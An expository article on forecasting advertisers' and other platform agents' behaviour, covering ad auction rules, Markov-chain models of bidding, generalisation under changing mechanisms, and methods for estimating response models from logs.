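# Predicting strategic agents on a platform that learns from them: data, models and generalisation

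## The platform, the agents and the prediction task

Agent behaviour prediction is the task of forecasting what self-interested participants on an online platform will do next, from a record of their past actions and what the platform told them about the results. *Agent Behavior Prediction and Its Generalization Analysis* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2014) named the task and describes a system with three kinds of player: the platform, users and agents. The platform owns the system and sets its rules. Users arrive at random with needs, and agents compete to meet those needs, choosing their actions for their own gain. The platform matches users with agents, takes its share of the money and reports to the agents on how they did, and the agents then adjust their actions. The rules for ranking, matching and charging are called the mechanism, and the report to the agents is called the feedback.

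The standard example is sponsored search, the sale of advertising positions next to search results. The platform is the search engine, the users are people typing queries and the agents are advertisers. Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk also fit this description, with workers who revise their minimum pay or available hours after seeing their ratings and earnings. So do app stores, where developers reprice and upgrade their apps in response to downloads and reviews.

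### The ad auction

An advertiser chooses a keyword and submits a bid, the most it will pay for one click. The bid stands until the advertiser changes it, which it may do at any time. Whenever a user types the keyword, the search engine ranks the competing ads, shows the top few and charges an advertiser only if the user clicks its ad.

From 1997, the company later known as Overture charged each advertiser its own bid. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) illustrates the effect with a small example. Suppose a click is worth 10 dollars to one advertiser, 4 to another and 2 to a third, and the page has room for two ads. The 4-dollar advertiser bids 2.01 to be sure of a place. The 10-dollar advertiser then needs only 2.02 to take the top position, so the 4-dollar advertiser bids 2.03, and the bids never settle. The advertiser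 that can rebid fastest has the advantage, so advertisers had good reason to spend money on bidding robots.

In February 2002 Google changed the rule so that an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below, give or take a cent. Economists call this the generalized second-price auction. If the three advertisers in the example bid what a click is worth to them, the top one pays 4 dollars and the next pays 2. None of them can do better by changing its bid alone, which makes their bids an equilibrium. Edelman and colleagues prove that bidding one's true value is not an equilibrium in general. Although the advertisers and their values are the same under both rules, a log of bids from the older auction would have been a poor guide to bidding in the newer one. The difference was less clear in practice than in the example, since researchers have found fluctuating bids under both rules.

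Search engines also learned to weigh bids by quality. In the version that He, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A Game-theoretic Machine Learning Approach for Revenue Maximization in Sponsored Search*, set out, each ad has a quality score derived from the predicted probability that a user will click on it. The engine ranks ads by bid times quality score. An advertiser whose ad gets a click pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position:

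price per click = (next ad's bid × next ad's quality score) ÷ own quality score

The platform decides how strongly the score counts. In the early 2000s, Yahoo! gave every ad the same score, so bids alone decided the order. Other engines have used the click probability as the score, or that probability raised to some power. The example below uses invented figures, in dollars per click, to compare two of these rules on the same three bids for a page with two positions.

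| Advertiser | Bid | Click probability | Ranking by bid × probability | Ranking by bid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.05 | second place, pays 1.20 | first place, pays 3.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 0.10 | first place, pays 2.00 | second place, pays 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.06 | no place | no place |

Present-day auctions are more complicated. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors, which include minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition and the context of the search in addition to the bid and the quality of the ad. The basic auction format seems to have survived. "We run a generalized second price auction," Google staff wrote in an undated internal slide deck that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over search.

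After each period the advertiser gets its report, which in research from the 2010s typically gave the number of times the ad appeared, the number of clicks, the average position and the average cost per click. He et al. describe how advertisers usually react. An advertiser with fewer clicks than it hoped for raises its bid, and one with enough clicks at too high a cost lowers it. The platform chooses what the report contains. Google withdrew average position from the end of September 2019 and pointed advertisers to measures of how often their ads appear at the top of the page (*Average position sunset begins the week of September 30th*, 2019). A model that used average position to predict Google advertisers' bids would then have lost that input.

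### The task in symbols

The joint behaviour in round t is bₜ, a list with one entry per agent; in the table it is (4, 3, 1). The users who arrive in that round are uₜ, and the feedback is hₜ, which also has one entry per agent. The platform computes hₜ from bₜ and uₜ by a fixed procedure. The task is to learn a function f that takes bₜ and hₜ and returns a forecast of bₜ₊₁, either as a single guess or as a probability for each possible next action. Tian and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends on only a finite number of its past actions, because people's memory is limited. They base the forecast on the latest round alone mainly to keep the statement simple, and say that their analysis extends to a longer history.

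The mechanism enters f only through the feedback, which He and colleagues write as a function of the bids, the users and the auction rule. For the bids (4, 3, 1), the platform reports second place at 1.20 a click to advertiser A under one rule and first place at 3.00 under the other. A model of this form can therefore predict bids under rules the platform has never used, by computing the feedback those rules would produce and applying f to it. The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether A reacts to a given report in the same way whatever rule produced it.

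Tian and colleagues write that platforms can use such forecasts to build tools that help agents improve their results, which attract more agents, and to improve the rules for ranking ads or assigning tasks. The Google slides describe a more specific use, which is predicting how advertisers will respond to "pricing launches", changes to the auction that draw more money from them. Advertisers may lower their bids, change their targeting or "downright leave the auction". Before a launch, the staff therefore sort search queries into small markets within which advertisers mostly compete with one another. They apply the new pricing to a random selection of these markets for several weeks, then fit models that predict the response to a full launch at different strengths of the change. Google would have little need for these experiments if it could predict the response from its old logs.

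### Error on the log and error on what comes next

To compare candidate models one needs a measure of how wrong a forecast is, called a loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss over the T recorded rounds:

training error = (1/T) × the sum over t = 1, …, T of loss( f(bₜ, hₜ), bₜ₊₁ )

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest training error from some family of models. The platform's aim, however, is a low expected error, which is the average loss over the situations the model will meet, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can compute the expected error, because those probabilities are unknown. The gap between the training error and the expected error is the generalisation error, and a model generalises well when this gap is small.

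The gap between training error and expected error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a model that only stores each recorded pair of behaviour and feedback, along with the behaviour that followed, has zero training error if no pair occurs twice, but it cannot predict what follows a pair it has not stored. Statistical learning theory rules out this sort of failure by restricting the family of models and assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. The training data are then a representative sample of future data. As the sample grows, the training error of every model in the family approaches its expected error, so the model with the lowest training error also performs nearly as well on new data as the best model in the family.

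Behaviour logs do not satisfy the assumption. The bids that f has to predict in one round are among its inputs in the next, and the feedback makes each agent's next move depend on what the others did. Machine-learned models of advertisers were already outperforming older methods in experiments when Tian and colleagues called it an open question whether minimising error on such logs had any theoretical justification.

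### Three starting assumptions

A forecaster has to assume something about why agents act as they do. Economists usually start by assuming full rationality, meaning that each agent knows what a click is worth to it, understands the rules and picks the bid that serves it best given the others' bids. The forecaster then predicts behaviour by solving for an equilibrium. The main advantage of this approach is that when the rules change, the forecaster can solve the new game without any logs from it. There is also some evidence for the approach. Edelman and colleagues cite the economist Hal Varian, who found that a refined kind of equilibrium described the basic pattern of prices in Google's auction data "reasonably accurately".

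The assumption looks weak, though, when the task is to predict a particular advertiser's next bid rather than aggregate pricing patterns. He et al. point out that some advertisers seldom change their bids, some bid close to the optimum and others do not come near it. The theory also does not always give a single forecast. Advertisers can rebid at any time, so the auction is a repeated game, and Edelman et al. acknowledge that such a game has an extremely large set of equilibria. To get a usable answer, they analyse a single round and add restrictions on how advertisers behave.

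Advertisers' limited information is a further difficulty, though how much they can see has varied. He and colleagues write that an advertiser sees only the results of its own ad. In 2006, however, Yahoo! let advertisers look up their competitors' bids, and Google published estimates from which they could infer a good deal. The auction's rules are harder to see, since Google names its six factors without giving the formula. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the antitrust case requires Google to report periodically to a technical committee on changes to its text-ad auction, including the public notice it gave of each change or its reason for giving none. Google's vice president Mulholland (2026) announced an appeal in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, and Google has asked the court to pause some of the remedies.

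Many machine-learning researchers took the opposite approach and treated bids as draws from a fixed distribution that did not depend on the auction's rules. To evaluate a new auction, one then replays the old bids through it and adds up the revenue. This is easy and requires no theory of advertisers. It may be good enough for a minor change over a few days, since many advertisers leave their bids alone. But consider advertiser A in the table. Replaying its 4-dollar bid under ranking by bid alone brings in 3.00 dollars a click, up from 1.20, and the analyst counts the increase as a gain. However, A's cost per click would be two and a half times as high, so it may well cut its bid. An auction tuned to the old bids stops being optimal once advertisers respond to it, which He et al. call the second-order effect.

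The remaining option is to learn from data how agents respond. Liu, Chen and Qin (2015) turned this into a research programme in *Mechanism Learning with Mechanism Induced Data*. They propose replacing the rational agent with a behaviour model fitted to logs, and treating those logs as a product of the mechanism in force when the platform recorded them. The platform would then choose its rules by predicting how agents would respond to each candidate, as He and colleagues had already done by simulation. This approach overlaps with the economists' approach, since one of the models that Liu and colleagues count as learned starts from an agent who makes the best response and estimates from data how willing and how able real agents are to make it.

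Learning a model of behaviour from data does not require agents to be fully rational, but it still rests on assumptions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing rules in this way presupposes logs comprehensive enough to yield a model that is valid for any new mechanism, and that this assumption sometimes fails. They distinguish static behaviour models, in which the agent reacts in a fixed way and only the feedback varies, from dynamic ones, in which the agent learns and the way it reacts drifts. For agents that learn, they suggest that the platform gather data while trying out different rules. In 2015 they knew of no formal attempt to do so, and much of their paper lists open problems, beginning with how to collect suitable training and test data.

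### Same rules, or changed ones

"Does the model generalise?" can thus mean two different things. The first is whether the model will predict the next rounds if the platform keeps its rules and everything else stays the same. This is a fairly ordinary statistical question. The rounds depend on one another, which complicates it, but past and future rounds come from the same process, so a longer log may help.

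It can also mean asking whether the model will predict behaviour after the platform has changed something. In that case, a longer log from before the change may not help at all. Suppose advertiser A has never paid more than 1.50 a click. Ten thousand further rounds under the same rules would teach the model more about how A reacts to prices below 1.50, but nothing about what A does at 3.00. A may react differently even to familiar feedback if it has realised that the rules are different and has begun to experiment.

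Using the predictor can change agents' behaviour even if the platform's rules stay the same because, as Tian and colleagues note, agents also observe what the platform does with its predictions and adjust to that. If a search engine builds a bid-suggestion tool on the model and advertisers follow the suggestions, the next log records the behaviour of people who have the tool, whereas the model learned from people who did not. Low error on held-back rounds of the old log is therefore evidence that the model predicts well while the rules and the platform's use of the model stay the same, but only weak evidence that it will predict well after either changes.

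## Why the rounds are not independent samples

A log of a thousand rounds would amount to a thousand independent samples only if the bids in one round had no bearing on the bids in the next. Tian and colleagues replace that assumption with a model of how each round leads to the next. They assume that the users who arrive in each round, uₜ, are independent draws from one distribution, and they write η for the fixed procedure by which the platform computes the feedback:

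hₜ = η(uₜ, bₜ)

Each agent then picks its next action with probabilities that depend only on its own last action and its own feedback. The model also has only finitely many actions and feedback values, which is a fairly harmless restriction because bids have a smallest unit and a practical upper limit.

Tian and colleagues let uₜ include what the user would click on under every possible ranking of the ads. The agents' bids determine which ranking the user sees but do not affect what the user would click on under each one, so uₜ can be treated as independent of the agents.

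Once the agents have their feedback, they act separately, so the probabilities of their actions multiply. If advertiser A raises its bid with probability 0.5 and advertiser B leaves its bid alone with probability 0.8, both happen with probability 0.4. This makes the model far easier to estimate. With ten bid levels and ten feedback values, one advertiser's responses fill a table of 1,000 probabilities, so three advertisers need 3,000. A joint table for all three would have a billion entries. The agents are independent only given their feedback, so the model allows their actions to be correlated. For example, on a day when few people search, all three may get few clicks and raise their bids.

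### One advertiser, two bids

In the simplest example, with invented numbers, a single advertiser bids Low or High and gets few or many clicks. The probability of many clicks is 0.3 when it bids Low and 0.7 when it bids High. The advertiser responds as follows.

| Current bid | Clicks | Probability that the next bid is Low | Probability that the next bid is High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | few | 0.4 | 0.6 |
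| Low | many | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High | few | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| High | many | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. In the simplest kind, a time-homogeneous chain, the probability of each move never changes. The advertiser's probability of moving from Low to High, however, is 0.6 after few clicks and 0.1 after many. Tian and colleagues therefore call the sequence of bids a Markov chain in a random environment, where the environment is the feedback.

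The term "random environment" does not quite fit here, because the bid affects the clicks. *Ergodic properties of some Markov chains models in random environments* (Truquet, 2021) gives the usual definition, in which the environment affects the chain but the chain does not affect the environment. Under that definition, knowing the later environment would not change the probability of the next bid. Here it does. After a Low bid and few clicks, the next bid is High with probability 0.6, but the probability is 0.78 given that the next round also brought many clicks. The stream of users would qualify as an environment in the usual sense, and Tian and colleagues' proof does not depend on the term.

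What they need is a process with fixed probabilities, because the standard theorems apply to those. They get one by grouping the feedback, the behaviour and the next behaviour into a single state, zₜ = (hₜ, bₜ, bₜ₊₁). Consecutive states overlap, because the last entry of one is the middle entry of the next. If a state ends in behaviour m, the probability that the next state is (k, m, n) is

P( η(u, m) = k ) × Mₖ(m, n)

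The first factor is the probability that the users produce feedback k when the agents do m. The second is the probability that agents who did m and received k do n next. In the example, a state that ends in Low leads to (few, Low, High) with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and this is the same in round 5 and round 5,000. The grouped chain has eight states instead of two, but its transition probabilities no longer change. Each state also contains the data needed to score one forecast, so the training error is an average over the states the chain visits.

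He and colleagues get fixed probabilities more simply, by averaging over the users. A Low bid then becomes High with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and a High bid becomes Low with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31. So the bids alone form an ordinary chain for an observer who ignores the clicks. In the long run, moves up must be as frequent as moves down, so the share of High bids is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.31), or 59%. The long-run shares of High and Low bids are the chain's stationary distribution. The averaged chain is enough to compute them, but studying a predictor that takes feedback as an input requires the grouped chain.

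### The two conditions

Any Markov chain with finitely many states and fixed probabilities has at least one stationary distribution. It needs to have only one, and to approach it from every starting point, because otherwise even a very long log might describe only the part of the system where the agents happened to start. Tian and colleagues prove this for the grouped chain under two conditions:

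- If the agents received the same feedback round after round, they could still get from any joint behaviour to any other, without being locked into a cycle. This must hold for every feedback value.
- Every feedback value has a positive probability after every joint behaviour.

The proof uses both conditions to show that a state with feedback k can be reached from any other state. This happens if k comes up and then repeats for as long as the agents need to reach the right behaviour. The second condition makes such a run possible, however unlikely, and the first guarantees that the agents can reach that behaviour during it.

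The second condition is hard to accept for ad auctions. Tian and colleagues concede that it is "not very intuitive" and suggest that it holds when the users are very numerous and varied. But more users do not help when the auction's rules exclude some combinations of bid and report. In a generalized second-price auction, no advertiser pays more than it bids, so one that bids 1 dollar a click cannot receive a report of 3 dollars a click.

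The first condition also fails for some ordinary advertisers. An advertiser that never lowers its bid after few clicks cannot return from High to Low while the clicks stay few. If an advertiser never changes its bid, it fails the condition outright, and so does the joint process.

These conditions are stronger than they need to be. Suppose the advertiser in the example never lowers its bid after few clicks and never raises it after many, so that two of the 0.1s in the table become zero. The first condition fails, but the bids still move up with probability 0.42 and down with probability 0.28, and they settle at 60% High. He and colleagues require only that the averaged probabilities all be positive, and even this is more than necessary. Whether a finite chain settles depends on which states it can reach from which others over several rounds, and the probabilities of those moves affect only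 the speed. *The stability of conditional Markov processes and Markov chains in random environments* (2008) recounts a result of the mathematician R. Cogburn that extends essentially the same principle to finite chains in random environments. A platform should therefore check whether its agents can move between the different regions of behaviour in its log. Advertisers that never move are best treated as part of the fixed background.

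### Dependence over time and dependence on the mechanism

In the example, the next bid is High with probability 69% after a High bid and 45% after a Low one. If the bids were independent draws, the probability would be 59% in both cases. This dependence over time fades quickly here, with the gap of 24 percentage points shrinking to about 6 after two rounds and to 1.4 after three. Its main effect is that neighbouring rounds partly repeat each other. For estimating the share of High bids, a thousand rounds are as informative as about 610 independent ones, and any theorem about sample size has to allow for this.

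Now suppose the platform starts placing another ad above this advertiser's. The probability of many clicks falls to 0.1 at Low and 0.5 at High, while the advertiser responds to few or many clicks as before.

| | Original rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of many clicks at Low | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of many clicks at High | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Low becomes High (average over users) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
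| High becomes Low (average over users) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Long-run share of High bids | 59% | 69% |

The long-run share of High bids depends on the mechanism, so it rises by ten points although the response rule is the same. A forecaster that uses only the last bid, and has an unlimited log from the original rules, will predict Low after a Low bid. That forecast is right 55% of the time under the original rules but only 45% of the time under the new ones. A forecaster that also uses the clicks will have learned the response table, which is still correct. Its error rate goes from 31% to 29% because the advertiser now spends a different share of its time in the situations that are hard to predict. To forecast the new long-run share of High bids, 69%, it would also need the new click probabilities.

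*Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* (2014) makes this distinction explicit by describing behaviour data as both "time-dependent and mechanism-dependent". Like He and colleagues, it makes the mechanism an input to the feedback function. In the notation of Tian and colleagues, the mechanism is part of η and has no symbol of its own. The grouped chain has fixed probabilities only because η stays the same throughout their proof. If the platform changed η in round 5,000, the rounds before and after would follow two different chains with different long-run shares. The expected error in their theorems is an average over the stationary distribution under the η that produced the log.

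Their proof therefore covers only dependence over time, which is less than their abstract suggests. The abstract opens with agents who change their behaviour "once the systems change due to the adoption of the prediction models". They leave jointly learning the mechanism and the behaviour model to future work.

The example also makes the forecaster's task easier because the response table stays the same when the rules change. Some field evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021), which studied website publishers that switched from second-price auctions to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. The study used data on four waves of switches between 2017 and 2020 on one large ad exchange, and compared the publishers that switched with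 others that had not. The price per ad shown jumped by 25% to 70%. After the three later waves, the increase tended to fade over 30 to 60 days, although some of these estimates are noisy, and the jump in the last wave was not statistically significant with better controls for earlier trends.

Goke and colleagues think that bidders at first failed to lower their bids enough for the new format and then gradually learned to. If so, the response table was changing. But a gradual change in prices does not prove this, since bids also take time to settle when the table is fixed. In the Low/High example, the share of High bids takes about three rounds to rise from 59% to 69%. Distinguishing the two explanations would require estimating the response table separately for the first weeks after the switch and for later weeks. Goke and colleagues could not do that because their data contain daily revenue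 for each publisher and bidder but no individual bids.

### What breaks the model

The grouped chain combines how often each behaviour leads to each kind of feedback with how agents respond to that feedback. A platform can estimate both from its log each month. Many of the model's failures would show up as drift in one of these estimates, and most of the others as a pattern in the forecast errors.

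**Long memory.** An advertiser with a monthly budget may raise its bid after a poor report on the 3rd, but do nothing after the same report on the 28th because it has spent its budget. In *AIGB*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that, in automated bidding on Alibaba's advertising platform, the correlation with the next state rose as they included more past states. They conclude that the Markov assumption does not apply to automated bidding. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a correlation, particularly as their state already includes the remaining budget and time. *AIGB-R1* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the next state may depend on the whole bidding history.

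If the next round depends on only the last few, the state can be redefined to include them. To find out how many rounds are needed, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, fit one model that predicts the next state from the present one and another that predicts the previous state. If the present state contains everything relevant, the errors of the two models should be unrelated. If they are related, the test fails, and one adds another past round to the state and tests again. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) gives a method for estimating the number of rounds directly. If the test still fails with many rounds included, Shi and colleagues suspect a hidden state, such as a budget that the log does not record or an agent's plans for later rounds. Their test assumes that the process is stationary, so a change of rules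 partway through the log could also make it fail.

**Shocks common to all agents.** A holiday or a news story can alter what users search for. Users are then no longer drawn from one distribution, and the same bids bring different feedback. In the log, the click rates at given bids would drift or follow the calendar while the response tables stayed the same. This failure is fairly mild, because a model of the responses can remain accurate. Truquet proves that long-run averages still converge when the environment is dependent over time, provided that it is stationary and its own averages converge. The proof gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to calculate a sample size. The failure is worse if the agents react to the shock directly, as when retailers raise their bids before Christmas whatever their last report contained. The forecasts would then be wrong in the same direction for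 many unrelated advertisers in the same round.

Rounds can also depend on one another because they involve the same user. *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (2026) models consecutive opportunities to show ads to a user who moves from page to page. This dependence matters if a round is a single ad impression, and probably much less if it is a day.

**Coordination.** Many advertisers do not set their own bids. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) combined data on large US advertisers with nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017, and found that intermediaries were involved in about 75% of the ad positions sold. Most of these intermediaries belonged to one of seven networks, so the same firm may well bid for competitors. Suppose three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 for a single position, and one agency handles the first two.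 The agency can cut the $3 bid to below $1, which reduces what its other client pays from $3 to $1. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) describes a slower tactic, in which the agency keeps a low-ranked client's bid down until an independent rival lowers its own.

The joint probability for clients of the same agency is no longer the product of their individual probabilities. The grouped chain still holds, because its proof uses only the joint probabilities Mₖ and does not require them to be products. A platform that knows which accounts an agency manages can treat them as a single agent, but this requires a much larger table. A platform that does not know can look for forecast errors that remain correlated between particular advertisers after it has accounted for their feedback. Economists use a similar idea to detect bid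 rigging. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) sets out conditions that competitive bids must satisfy, including independence after allowing for known differences between firms. However, passing such a test does not rule out coordination. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta analyse an agency that submits only bids an outsider could not distinguish from competitive ones. Mergers between agencies may provide better evidence, because advertisers that used to bid separately come under common management on a known date. Decarolis and Rovigatti use such changes to estimate that the average merger-related rise in concentration cut the platform's revenue by about 11%.

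**Agents joining and leaving.** The model has a fixed list of agents. Adding "absent" to the list of possible actions accommodates advertisers who come and go, but not those who leave for good. They can never return to their earlier behaviour, so the first condition fails, and if every advertiser eventually leaves, the only stationary distribution is an empty auction. New arrivals have no history to learn from, and they change everyone else's clicks at a given bid. In the log, the number of active advertisers would trend up or down, and click rates at given bids would jump when a large competitor arrived or left. A platform that fits its model only to advertisers present throughout will miss some of these effects, since those who left may have responded to bad reports quite differently from those who stayed.

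## Fitting a behaviour model from platform logs

In the Low/High example, the advertiser's response table was known. A real platform has only its log from which to estimate how each agent responds. It can count what happened after each situation in the log, or it can make assumptions about how agents choose, which also let it forecast responses in situations the log does not contain. Stronger assumptions let the platform estimate responses from less data, but they lead to larger errors if they are wrong.

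### Counting transitions

The simplest estimate of a response probability is a frequency. For one agent,

probability of bid n after bid m and feedback k = (rounds with bid m and feedback k, followed by bid n) ÷ (rounds with bid m and feedback k)

Estimating an advertiser's response table by counting its bids in the logs requires no theory of advertisers. With enough data, the estimates approach the true table, as long as that table stays fixed. In a thousand rounds, the Low/High advertiser bids Low and gets many clicks about 122 times. If it bids High next in 12 of those cases, the estimated probability of bidding High is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

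As the table grows, the log provides fewer observations of each situation. Ten bid levels and ten feedback values make 100 situations, so a thousand rounds give an average of ten visits to each, and an estimate of 0.6 from ten visits has a standard error of 0.15. The reports that He and colleagues consider contain impressions, clicks and average cost per click. Ten levels of each make 1,000 possible reports and, with ten bid levels, 10,000 situations. An hourly log would take almost 14 months to record 10,000 rounds, and most of them would fall in the same few situations.

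Counting is far harder for joint behaviour. With ten bids and ten feedback values per agent, the joint table grows from a billion entries for three agents to 10³⁰ for ten. Counting is therefore practical only with a separate table for each agent, which requires assuming, as Tian and colleagues do, that agents act separately once they have their feedback.

Empty cells cause another problem. The formula gives zero divided by zero for a situation that never occurred in the logs, and a probability of zero for a response that never occurred, even though that response may occur later. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, but where data are thin, the added number then mostly determines the forecast. Pooling advertisers fills more cells, but it assumes that businesses as different as a florist and an insurance company respond alike.

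Counting also treats bids as unrelated categories rather than numbers, so a thousand observations of what an advertiser does after paying 1.00 a click contribute nothing to the forecast for 1.01.

### A linear rule with random error

He and colleagues therefore also fit a parametric rule, meaning one with a fixed form and a few adjustable numbers. The probability of next bid b is proportional to e^(−(b − μ)²) for bids of zero or more. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on μ and cut off at zero. The centre depends on the current bid and the feedback:

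μ = w₁ × bid + w₂ × impressions + w₃ × clicks + w₄ × cost per click + w₅

The model needs only five weights, where dividing every variable into ten levels would require 100,000 probabilities. The platform chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between μ and the next recorded bid. This is almost the same as maximising the likelihood of the log, but the results differ slightly because the cut at zero matters for advertisers with low bids.

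Suppose the fitted rule for advertiser A puts the centre for the next bid at 0.95 times the current bid, minus 0.01 per click, minus 0.05 times the cost per click, plus 0.30. A bid of 4.00 with 12 clicks at 1.20 each gives a centre of 3.92. The same bid with 20 clicks at 3.00 each gives 3.75. The rule produces this second forecast even if A has never paid more than 1.50 a click, so the platform can use it to forecast bids under new auction rules. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on whether the linear relationship holds outside the range of A's data.

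He et al. report that the parametric rule was more efficient and more accurate than counting, but they give no figures. Their training bids came from a simulation in which some advertisers made best responses to their rivals, some maximised their expected payoff under uncertainty and the rest never changed their bids. The result is therefore evidence that the rule approximates this artificial mixture better than sparse counts do, but only weak evidence about real advertisers.

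The linear form also fits badly with the paper's own account of bidding, in which a high cost leads to a lower bid only if the advertiser has enough clicks. The formula lowers the predicted bid by the same amount per dollar of cost, regardless of clicks. Adding a term that multiplies clicks by cost would be an easy fix.

The width of the bell curve is a more serious problem. The formula fixes the standard deviation at about 0.71 in whatever unit the bids have. If that unit is the dollar and bids move in cents, the model gives an advertiser less than a 1% chance of leaving its bid unchanged, although many advertisers hardly ever change theirs. A platform can ignore the width if it only wants a single forecast, μ, but if it draws simulated bids from the curve, as He and colleagues did to choose auction rules, it will simulate far too much movement.

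A neural network could replace the line and take the same inputs. *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2017) defends models that use only bidders' observations and past bids, leaving out what a click is worth to them. It argues that bidders may not be rational by any standard, and that a value nobody can observe is little help in training. A reason to include the value anyway is that it should stay the same when the platform changes its rules, while a pattern fitted to past feedback may not.

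### Willingness, capability and constraint

*Predicting Advertiser Bidding Behaviors in Sponsored Search by Rationality Modeling* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2013) keeps the economists' assumption that advertisers look for the most profitable bid, but allows for advertisers who fail to find or place it. An advertiser may not try to find the best bid, may misjudge its rivals or may be unable to afford the bid it wants.

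Willingness is the probability that the advertiser tries to optimise in a given period. The model computes it by logistic regression from how often the advertiser has changed its bid, how long the present bid has stood, how many different bids it has tried and whether it has just had any clicks. Xu and colleagues train the regression on whether the bid changed. They acknowledge in a footnote that an advertiser may optimise and find that it already has the best bid, but the training data count it as unwilling. When the model then computes the best bid, it again allows for the present bid being the best, so it will tend to predict too few changes.

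Capability is the advertiser's accuracy about its rivals' bids, which it cannot see. The model starts from each rival's actual bid history, which the search engine knows, and adds a random error. One parameter sets how large the error can be and another whether it leans high or low. If the error can be at most one step and has no lean, the advertiser judges a rival's bid correctly half the time, and puts it one step too low or one step too high a quarter of the time each. Given these perceived bids, it picks the bid that maximises

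click rate of the position × (value of a click − price per click)

The number of combinations of rival bids grows exponentially with the number of advertisers, so Xu and colleagues draw combinations at random, solve for the best bid in each and use the resulting frequencies. The constraint shifts the best bid up or down by an amount that depends linearly on the remaining budget.

In an invented example, an advertiser now bids 2.00 and has a willingness to change its bid of 0.2. Its best bid is 2.00 in 70% of the random draws and 3.00 in the other 30%, but a tight budget lowers these to 1.50 and 2.50. The forecast is an 80% chance that the bid stays at 2.00, a 14% chance that it moves to 1.50 and a 6% chance that it moves to 2.50. Unlike the bell curve, this distribution can put most of its probability on no change.

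The model requires an estimate of what a click is worth to each advertiser. Xu and colleagues obtain this beforehand with an existing method and prove that sufficiently small errors in it do not matter, because positions on the page are discrete and the best position stays the same over a range of values.

Their data cover 160 profitable queries and 5,543 advertisers on a commercial search engine over 90 days in 2012. They used the first 50 days to estimate values and bid histories, the next 20 to fit the three components and the last 20 to test the forecasts. One of their two error measures, the expected distance between forecast and actual bids, was 8.9 for the full model and 14.6 without the budget constraint. It was 34.7 for a forecast of each advertiser's most frequent past bid, 35.4 for a random bid, 40.4 for a linear regression and 77.5 for a best response by advertisers who know their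 rivals' last bids. On this measure, assuming perfect rationality therefore gave worse forecasts than picking bids at random. On the other measure, which reflects the probability that each model gave to the actual bids, the full model again did best, and best response beat only the random bids.

These differences are large, but the comparison omits an obvious baseline, the forecast that every advertiser will repeat its last bid. The full model includes this forecast, weighted by one minus the willingness, and some of its lead may come from it. Xu and colleagues also used the forecast bids to predict clicks and revenue, with relative errors of 19% for clicks and 18% for revenue. Their model beat both of the earlier models they tested on revenue, but one of those models had a relative error of only 11% on clicks, so the paper's claim that its model beats both is true only for revenue.

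Xu and colleagues fit willingness in this model by minimising absolute error, choose the capability parameters from a grid of 121 pairs and fit the constraint by regression. Tian and colleagues simplify this procedure when they cite the model as an example of empirical risk minimisation, with the negative log-likelihood of past behaviour as the loss. A theorem about models that minimise one average loss does not automatically cover a model whose parts are fitted separately.

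### Agents as learners

In Xu and colleagues' model, an advertiser that is willing to change its bid goes straight to its best one. People who adjust bids by trial and error may reach their best bid gradually, so some researchers model them as no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the average payoff it would have received from the best single fixed bid in hindsight, minus the average payoff it actually received. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This assumption is weaker than assuming equilibrium, since agents in any of the usual equilibria have no regret.

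The agent's payoff in round t from bid b is

uₜ(b) = (v − pₜ(b)) × xₜ(b)

where v is the value of a click, pₜ(b) is the cost per click at that bid and xₜ(b) is the probability of a click. The platform can compute the two curves by rerunning past auctions with different bids, which leaves v as the unknown.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to narrow down v without knowing how the agent learns. If its regret is at most ε, then for every alternative bid

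v × (extra clicks per auction) ≤ (extra cost per auction) + ε

Suppose that a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 0.02 more clicks per auction for another $0.05. If the advertiser has no regret, it values a click at no more than $2.50. Suppose also that a lower bid would have lost 0.01 clicks per auction and saved $0.015. Then a click is worth at least $1.50 to the advertiser. Allowing a regret of half a cent per auction widens the range to $1.00–$2.75. To get a single estimate, one can take the value at which the advertiser's regret is smallest.

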